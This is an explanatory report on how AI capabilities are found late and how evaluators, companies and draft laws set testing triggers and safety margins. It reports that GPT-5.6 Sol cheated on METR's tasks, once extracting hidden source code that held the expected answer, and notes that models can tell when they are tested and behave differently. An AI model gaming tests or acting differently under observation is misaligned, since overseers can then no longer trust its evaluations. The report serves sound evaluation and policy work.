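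Anthropic also asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said it already could, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on scaffolds. Anthropic suspects these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with them further. The sample is small, but some respondents thought the finished model had capabilities still to be found.

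Early users can also overestimate a model. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic checked and found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified.

### Separating better testing from further training

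A higher score in a later test is a late discovery only to the extent that better testing, and not further training, produced it. Let S(c, t) be the score of checkpoint c under test method t. The total change between an old result and a new one then splits into two parts:

S(c<sub>2</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>) − S(c<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>1</sub>) = [S(c<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>) − S(c<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>1</sub>)] + [S(c<sub>2</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>) − S(c<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>)]

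A model's score can rise between checkpoints because of better testing or further training. Suppose a checkpoint scores 20% in March and its successor scores 50% in May with an improved scaffold. If the March checkpoint would reach 40% with the May scaffold, then 20 of the 30 points reflect ability it already had, and the other 10 come from further training. Separating the two requires running the old checkpoint again with the new method, which outsiders can do only if the developer keeps that checkpoint available.

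METR's work on GPT-4, which raised its result from 30% to 38%, belongs entirely to the first bracket, since OpenAI's weights did not change. The British tests of Mythos Preview are harder to classify because they covered more than one checkpoint. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

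If AISI kept the exercise and the budget the same, the rise from three successes to six came from further training or luck, not better testing. Luck is a plausible explanation, because two checkpoints that both had a true success rate of 45%, the average of the two results, would still differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time with ten attempts each. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

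The first result was a lower bound, because the model was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt and AISI expected it to do better with more. But the exercise was easier than a real attack in some ways, since it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. The model failed a second exercise, which simulates industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the part that involves ordinary office computers, so its ability to attack industrial equipment remains unknown.

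### One set of runs, three time horizons

More access does not always settle what a model can do. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version that METR calls "railfree", the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold. METR (2026) still produced three very different time horizons and endorsed none of them.

The cause was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a fault in the test software or using a method that the task forbids. In one run, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. The time horizon depends on what the testers do with those runs:

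| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

How testers count cheating can change the result a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, four fail honestly and three involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the testers discard those runs and 60% if cheating counts as success. In the first two cases the model falls below the 50% mark before it reaches tasks of this length, and in the third it is still above it.

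Counting cheating as failure probably makes the estimate too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success overstates the skill METR wanted to measure, because the model did not do the work. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts affects how often a model cheats, so a different prompt could have changed all three figures.

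METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. This is a sensible guess, but a trend gives little warning of a model that departs from it, and the scores came from OpenAI, the model's developer. A confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI the right to review METR's post, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

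METR notes that models can often tell when they are being tested and behave differently, which adds to the doubt about such results.

### Astra: late discovery or a precaution that worked

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against a written definition of danger. It had published the first version of its safety rules in December 2023, long before any of its models came near the Critical level. After a few days of tests in August 2026, staff could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

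The company spent the following weeks collecting stronger evidence. On its second test, built from recent security flaws, Astra did much better than Sol while writing far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level two days before the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company planned to give its most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers.

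For customers, the precaution seems to have worked. OpenAI acted on a suspicion without waiting for proof, and announced the possible danger 27 days before the first customer got the model.

On 7 August OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its strengthened security requirements, so some of that work had been running under weaker requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites the early evidence on Astra as one reason for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI has not said when staff first ran a version of the model with this skill. If a checkpoint from June already had it, OpenAI discovered the skill late, though its precautions still succeeded. OpenAI could settle this by running its August tests on older checkpoints and publishing the date of the first one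 that passes.

The warning also depended on OpenAI having decided in advance what to look for. Its rules cover biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and AI self-improvement. A dangerous skill outside those fields might not have prompted a warning.

At first there was little outside confirmation of Astra's capabilities. On 7 August OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, but its statement of 1 September bases the Critical finding on benchmarks and expert assessments and cites no results from those bodies. Epoch AI's results on open mathematical problems and ARC Prize's on puzzle games were among the earliest independent ones. Astra's best score on the puzzle games was 37 points higher with one scaffold than with the other. When customers began using Astra, outsiders were still finding out what it could do in these fields, for which OpenAI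 had set no warning threshold.

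## Forecasts, repeated tests and safety margins

OpenAI began to suspect that Astra was dangerous after a few days of tests, but by then Astra already existed. To act earlier, a developer or regulator would have to forecast the capability or test so often during training that a model could not get far past a warning level between tests. Both methods will have some error, which a trigger set below the dangerous level can allow for.

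### What scaling laws predict

Developers can predict one property of a model accurately before they train it. This is its pre-training loss, the average of −log p over a large body of text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Scaling laws are formulas that relate the loss to the size of the training run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this one:

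loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain no matter how large the training run. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. If the developer uses ten times the compute and divides the increase evenly between weights and text, the loss falls to 1.86. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14.4% to 15.5%. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the formula and got different constants but kept its mathematical form.

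According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a law of this kind to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. It also predicted how many HumanEval coding problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much. Other abilities were harder to predict. In one test, Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew at the time. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

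The loss is an average over every kind of text, so the same small drop could come with a large gain in chemistry or none. A developer who knows the loss will be 1.86 still does not know whether the model will be able to write a working cyberattack.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and then their scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10<sup>23</sup>. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted that the larger models would also fail.

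Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss. When the team scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved smoothly.

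The effect is easy to reproduce. If a task has ten steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability p<sup>10</sup>:

| Success on each step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

Suppose the five columns represent five successive models. A tester who gives each model 20 tries at the whole task may well record no successes for the first three, which would make the fourth and fifth look like a sudden breakthrough. Scoring the steps separately would show a steady gain of ten points from each model to the next.

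Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under smooth scoring rules.

An attacker needs the whole task to work, so the steep bottom row of the table is the one to use for estimating danger. The top row is better for giving a warning, provided somebody has identified the steps in advance and can grade each one. The two sides of the dispute therefore disagree less about safety than the titles of their papers suggest. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that a smooth measure often exists, but a forecaster still has to find it before the jump, and there is no measure at all for a skill that nobody has thought to test.

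### Forecasting agents by the length of their tasks

Most benchmarks are poorly suited to long-range forecasts. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly everything right on a test, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Today's tests can't be used to forecast how well much later models will perform, because the tests that would challenge those models don't exist yet.

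METR's time horizon gets around this by measuring every task in the time a skilled person needs for it. For its first study, in 2025, METR combined three benchmarks. One consisted of 66 small pieces of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, while another had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. This let METR put GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years apart, on one chart. The horizons lay close to a line of steady doubling, which gives the forecast

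H(t) = H<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>t/d</sup>

where H<sub>0</sub> is the horizon today, t the number of months ahead and d the doubling time in months.

METR first estimated the doubling time d at seven months. An essay on the 2026 update to the chart, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the newer pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR initially gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. That figure has to double five times to reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. This takes nearly three years at the old rate and about a year and a half at the new one.

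A forecast's starting point is uncertain too. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the upper end of METR's range for the model's time horizon was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. At an 80% success rate the horizon was 27 minutes, less than a tenth of the nearly five hours in the title, so a forecast or rule expressed in hours means little without a success rate.

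These forecasts concern new models, and it is harder to forecast how much people will add to an old one. Eli and Joel, who worked on the question for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to extend the estimates of Davidson and colleagues into a trend for compute-equivalent gain over time. They got only very rough rates and concluded that the data were insufficient. They want experiments on how well enhancements combine, and measurements of dangerous skills instead of general benchmarks. They focus on models whose weights are public or stolen, because the abilities of these models keep growing as people build on them and the developer can no longer do anything about it.

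### How forecasts have fared

The best-known early miss shows how much enhancing a model after pre-training can throw off a forecast. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score any model would reach on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. The central estimate was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva reached 50.3%. Its base model, PaLM, scored 8.8%. Further training raised this to 33.6%, and taking a majority vote over many answers added the rest. The forecast was reasonable for pre-trained models but far too low for what developers could achieve by enhancing one.

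The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts and from people with a strong forecasting record, and both groups have made similar errors. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that a system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the skilled forecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The median forecast from the institute's more recent panel was that models would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competition programming problems, but they reached 33%.

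The pace of AI research has also surprised specialists. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that METR's team had not expected much acceleration in 2026, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

These misses all went in the same direction, but they are a biased sample. Forecasters mostly answer questions about benchmarks, and developers work hard to raise benchmark scores. Progress on less popular problems can be slower. In Steinhardt's exercise, for example, models fell short of the forecast on resisting deliberately misleading images. Second Thoughts also argues that people over-read METR's first chart as a forecast of human-level AI within five years, although it was evidence against the most aggressive predictions. Still, a regulator who relied on the median forecast would have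 been late on programming and mathematics, the fields closest to cyberattacks and AI research.

### Testing during training

A developer who can't rely on forecasts can test checkpoints during training. The usual plan has two stages. The developer runs a quick automated set of questions on each checkpoint, and if the score passes an alert level, experts do slower and more careful tests. OpenAI's April 2025 rules follow this plan, and the company calls the two stages scalable evaluations and deep dives. Google DeepMind uses the term "early warning evaluations" for tests with an alert level set below the capability it is worried about.

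A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training is hard to test properly because it can hardly follow instructions. GPT-4's base model completed about 5% of METR's tasks, compared with 30% for the later version. To find out what a checkpoint could become, a developer has to copy it, give the copy some post-training and test that. Few developers could do this every week with their best methods, so the copy will usually be weaker than the eventual product.

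Some early-warning methods try to detect a skill before the model can use it from start to finish. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed dividing a long task into milestones, measuring the success rate at each and multiplying the rates, as in the ten-step table. A tester can then estimate a success rate of one in a thousand without running thousands of attempts. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared the method's estimates with real success rates and found that many were too low. One possible reason is that an agent may reach the goal by a route that the milestones leave out. Underestimates are the more serious error for a warning system because they can delay the warning.

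Quick tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in everyday use, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did. Developers can therefore also survey their own staff, who work with new models every day. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because the staff survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that gives earlier warning of progress. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

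### When companies promise to test again

The first safety rules at all three leading developers set the interval between tests in terms of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a limit in months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months. 2024: a fourfold increase, or six months' worth of accumulated enhancements | 2026: a risk report covering its models every three to six months |
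| Google DeepMind | 2024: every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: "regularly", and whenever a model may show an exceptional increase in capability |
| OpenAI | 2023: every twofold increase in effective compute, or a major advance in algorithms | 2025: before releasing a frontier model, after a significant change in how people can use it, or after an unexpectedly large gain from an update |

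Anthropic's 2023 policy also contained an explicit safety margin. The company designed its tests to give a warning while a model was still about a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Since it would test at every fourfold increase, a model could grow by a further factor of 1.5 while staff ran the tests and decided what to do. Step-by-step prompting, a post-training enhancement, was worth at least a ninefold increase in training compute on one mathematics test. An unforeseen technique of that size could therefore have used up the whole sixfold margin without any further training. The three-month rule was the only protection against this, and it worked only if testers had found the technique by then.

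The later rules respond to a real problem, because effective compute is hard to define once much of a model's improvement comes from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 list also covers events that the old multiples missed, such as letting customers fine-tune an existing model. But outsiders could at least try to check a fourfold increase, while "regularly" is too vague to check. Anthropic's risk reports are the exception, with a stated interval in months. The February and August 2026 reports came out six months apart, at the long end of that interval.

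Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the rules of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, and that companies must update their safeguards when scaffolds improve, even if the model's own capabilities have not changed.

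Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Two of the study's four categories are relevant to enhancements that appear after a test. Such an enhancement changes what a threshold means, which falls under risk analysis, and what a company has to watch for afterwards, which falls under risk treatment. The median score was 17% in risk analysis and 21% in risk treatment. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would still score only 39% in risk analysis, the lowest such maximum of the four categories. The scores measure what companies have written down, and some may do more in practice. Stelling and colleagues also found that revisions had weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

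### Deriving a safety margin

If the time between tests is known, a regulator can calculate how far below the danger level a trigger has to be. Suppose a test records a time horizon of R hours. The best result that anyone could get from the same model is g × R, where g is the elicitation factor. The developer goes on training, and by the time someone has tested again and acted on the result, t months have passed. If horizons double every d months, the best obtainable horizon is then

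g × R × 2<sup>t/d</sup>

For this to stay at or below the danger level, R must be no higher than

trigger level = danger level / (g × 2<sup>t/d</sup>)

With a danger level of 160 hours, an elicitation factor of 2, a total delay of six months and a doubling time of four months, the trigger level is about 28 hours. The delay allows 1.5 doublings, which is a growth factor of 2.83. Multiplying this by the elicitation factor gives 5.66, and 160 divided by 5.66 is about 28. With a doubling time of three months, the growth factor is 4 and the trigger level falls to 20 hours.

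The danger level and g are illustrative. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 160 hours, and different dangers probably begin at different points. The evidence on g is also wide-ranging. When METR compared its own scaffolds with the commercial ones, it found no improvement, which suggests a factor near 1 for software work if the original test was competent. AISI's larger token limit, on the other hand, raised the horizon of the best models on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14, a factor of 7. The trigger level depends heavily on which of these is closer to the truth:

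| Elicitation factor | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 57 hours | 40 hours |
| 2 | 44 hours | 28 hours | 20 hours |
| 7 | 13 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours |

Some of the growth in recorded horizons comes from testers using better scaffolds, so an estimate of d already includes part of what g is meant to cover. Applying both in full makes the trigger somewhat too strict.

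The delay is the only quantity a regulator can shorten. Cutting it from six months to three raises the trigger in the main example from 28 hours to 48, so a developer that agrees to more frequent tests could train further before the rule applied. Testing alone can't eliminate the delay. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was at the Critical level to confirming it. METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November, almost four months after the July date of the models it assessed. Horizons that double every four months would nearly double in that time.

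Measurements can also be too imprecise to show whether a model has reached a trigger. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon only as "at least 16 hours", so it could not have told whether the model was above or below a 28-hour trigger. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating, and so fall on both sides of that trigger. A cautious rule would compare the trigger with the upper end of the range rather than the central estimate. Under that rule, Opus 4.5, with a central estimate of under five hours and an upper end of over 20, would already have reached the stricter 20-hour trigger.

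The safety margin has to be much larger for a model whose weights are public, because outsiders have unlimited time to raise g. Eli and Joel's attempt suggests that nobody can yet forecast how much they will raise it.

### Whether growth is steady

The formula assumes that horizons keep doubling at the same rate throughout the delay. METR's estimate of the doubling time has dropped from seven months to under four, which shows that the rate can change within a couple of years. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If so, a margin calculated from the recent rate would be wider than necessary, and the rules would apply to developers too early.

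Progress can also come in jumps. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of ordinary progress in two months, possibly because Anthropic had trained a larger class of model than before. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. The size of the jump is uncertain because Anthropic calculated it from its own internal benchmarks and may have optimised its models for them. If one such jump fell within a six-month delay, the period would contain 12 months of ordinary progress, raising the growth factor from 2.83 to 8 and lowering the safe trigger from 28 hours to 10.

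Gradual acceleration causes a similar problem. Suppose the doubling time is four months when a regulator sets the 28-hour trigger, and drops to two months halfway through the delay. A model that tested just below the trigger would reach the danger level after four and a half months, six weeks before anyone was due to act. A safe trigger would have been about 17 hours.

Some researchers expect such an acceleration because AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. A forecast based on a steady doubling time would then fail when it mattered most, and the recent trend would give no warning.

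### Anthropic's pace in 2026

METR has tried to measure whether this is happening at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked there with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

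The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of a capability index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than others.

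METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI's contribution to research, mostly through assisting staff rather than working alone. In informal polls, employees who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, and a company does not speed up by the same factor as one person's tasks.

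Outsiders could not have measured this pace from released models. The data included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October, and thezvi notes that the public models alone instead fit a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

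The effect on a safety margin can be estimated roughly. Suppose horizons doubled every four months at the earlier pace, and that a faster rise in the index shortens the doubling time in proportion. With a danger level of 160 hours, an elicitation factor of 2 and a six-month delay, the trigger then falls as follows:

| Pace compared with before | Doubling time | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 4 months | 28 hours |
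| 1.3 times | 3.1 months | 21 hours |
| 1.9 times | 2.1 months | 11 hours |
| 3 times | 1.3 months | 3.5 hours |

Both assumptions are debatable. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and Infobae reports METR's caution that the baseline period may have been unusually slow. METR also thinks it may have underestimated the acceleration if automating further research tasks speeds progress up again. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 alone moves the trigger from 21 hours to 3.5, so even a regulator with METR's access could not have justified a precise margin in November 2026.

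Few others can check the estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning level if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration. In its August risk report, the company said that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging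 Indicators* (2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

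In a filing for its stock market listing on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November, its documentation for Mythos 5.2 said that the model probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

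The policy allows this because the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. Benchmark scores rise only after the research that improves them, so a company that waited for scores to confirm a faster trend would decide after the work was done. Zinner points out a drawback of deciding earlier. The filing does not identify the future models or give the amount or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic kept out of the public assessment.

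## How laws and proposed bans define their triggers

Anthropic wrote its own warning level, judges whether its models have met it, and can change the wording. A law needs a trigger that a court can apply to every developer, including those that want to avoid it. How the law defines the trigger determines whether anyone has to measure a capability and, if so, under what conditions.

Some triggers require no testing of AI. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws that protect the public from AI's dangers. The U.S. Senate (2026) referred it to its commerce committee. Inspectors could check for violations by looking at building sites. But existing data centres would keep running, and the ban would not address a newly discovered ability in an old model.

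### Three triggers in one American bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence, a ban on systems with certain warning signs and a temporary pause on advanced AI, each with its own trigger.

The Sanders bill counts a system as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The first is that it outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks. The second is that it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

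Three weeks earlier, the sponsors had worded the first definition differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the planned bill, included any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Orlando Advocate's reprint of the press release on the bill's introduction, sets a higher bar, with "exceeds" and "most domains". The release also leaves out the words about modification, but press releases often shorten definitions, so the omission doesn't show that the sponsors abandoned the idea.

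The missing words, "can easily be modified to exhibit", matter when a capability is discovered late. A model does not yet exhibit a dangerous ability that nobody has found. If the definition includes those words, it applies to the model from the day the developer fixes its weights, even if nobody adds the tools that bring out the ability until a year later. The legal definition then covers part of the elicitation gap.

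The word "easily" is hard to apply because the summary gives no measure of ease, such as money, time or expertise. Toolformer's fine-tuning sounds easy because it took a tiny fraction of the original training compute, but Cursor's retraining of Kimi K2.5 doesn't, because it took several times the original compute. Land's puzzle system is harder to place, because he worked alone and changed no weights but needed a good deal of skill.

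The second trigger is a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen, in the magazine Reason (November 2026), quotes the bill's definition of these as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by six examples. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one such characteristic, and deployment includes use inside a company. The examples include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

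The pause has the simplest trigger. It applies to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, according to the bill's section-by-section summary, which Stan cites. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had all its staff and had issued clear rules. From then on, companies could build or sell advanced AI only if the department had chartered them, and they would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release.

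### Monitoring, proof and status

The sponsors want the department to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", so officials could test checkpoints during training and re-examine models already on sale. This matters more because possession is banned, so a company that lawfully holds a model could later be in breach, without changing the weights, if someone showed that the model had a listed trait.

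People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The penalties also cover attempts, so prosecutors could act before a banned system exists if they can show that the developer was trying to build one.

Schlangen reports that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove that the system had the forbidden ability and that the defendant at least knew of a serious risk that it did. The second requirement protects a developer whose good-faith tests missed the ability. It also gives a careless developer a reason not to test for it, though deliberately avoiding a test could itself be evidence of recklessness.

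Some people who favour a ban think liability should not depend on what the developer knew. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* calls for strict liability, under which prosecutors or regulators need not prove intent, and compares AI regulation to product safety and export controls. This would remove the incentive for developers to stay ignorant of what their models can do, but it would also punish them for abilities nobody could have found at the time, which is hard to defend when the punishment is 20 years in prison.

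The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree even on milder rules. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers in the November elections.

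### A British bill and an American testing programme

In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British parliament. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. The bill's definition, quoted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers systems that can seriously damage British security through their "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It does not compare AI with human intelligence. The bill would also provide for monitoring and restricting precursors to these systems, and create criminal offences. Pinsent Masons notes that bills introduced by individual members without government backing very rarely become law.

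A definition based on outcomes is hard to test. No one can check whether a system could neutralise the police or the army without something close to that happening, so a prosecutor would have to argue from narrower tests. This is the main complaint in the lawyer's essay, which argues that the law has to act before the harm and should ban concrete precursors, as nuclear treaties did. Both the British and the American bills add precursors to their definitions, but a trait such as "deceive humans" is still far vaguer than a quantity of enriched uranium.

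S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would instead make the government do the testing. According to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a company could not deploy an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with the testing programme, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The tests would have to include attacks that match or exceed real-world methods of breaking a model's safeguards. This sets a standard for how hard testers must try, which the definitions in the superintelligence bans lack, but the standard is based on methods outsiders already use, not ones they might invent later.

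The bill also has a trigger based on a forecast. Officials would have to prepare options for government oversight, possibly including nationalisation, for use if superintelligence "seems likely to arise" (wording from congress.wiki). This trigger could be met before there is a finished model to test, but the provision only requires planning.

### The EU's presumption

The European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to those with "systemic risk". Providers may still build and sell these models, but they have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act can therefore use a crude trigger without doing much harm, since a developer whose harmless model crosses the line faces paperwork and tests, while under a criminal ban it could face prosecution.

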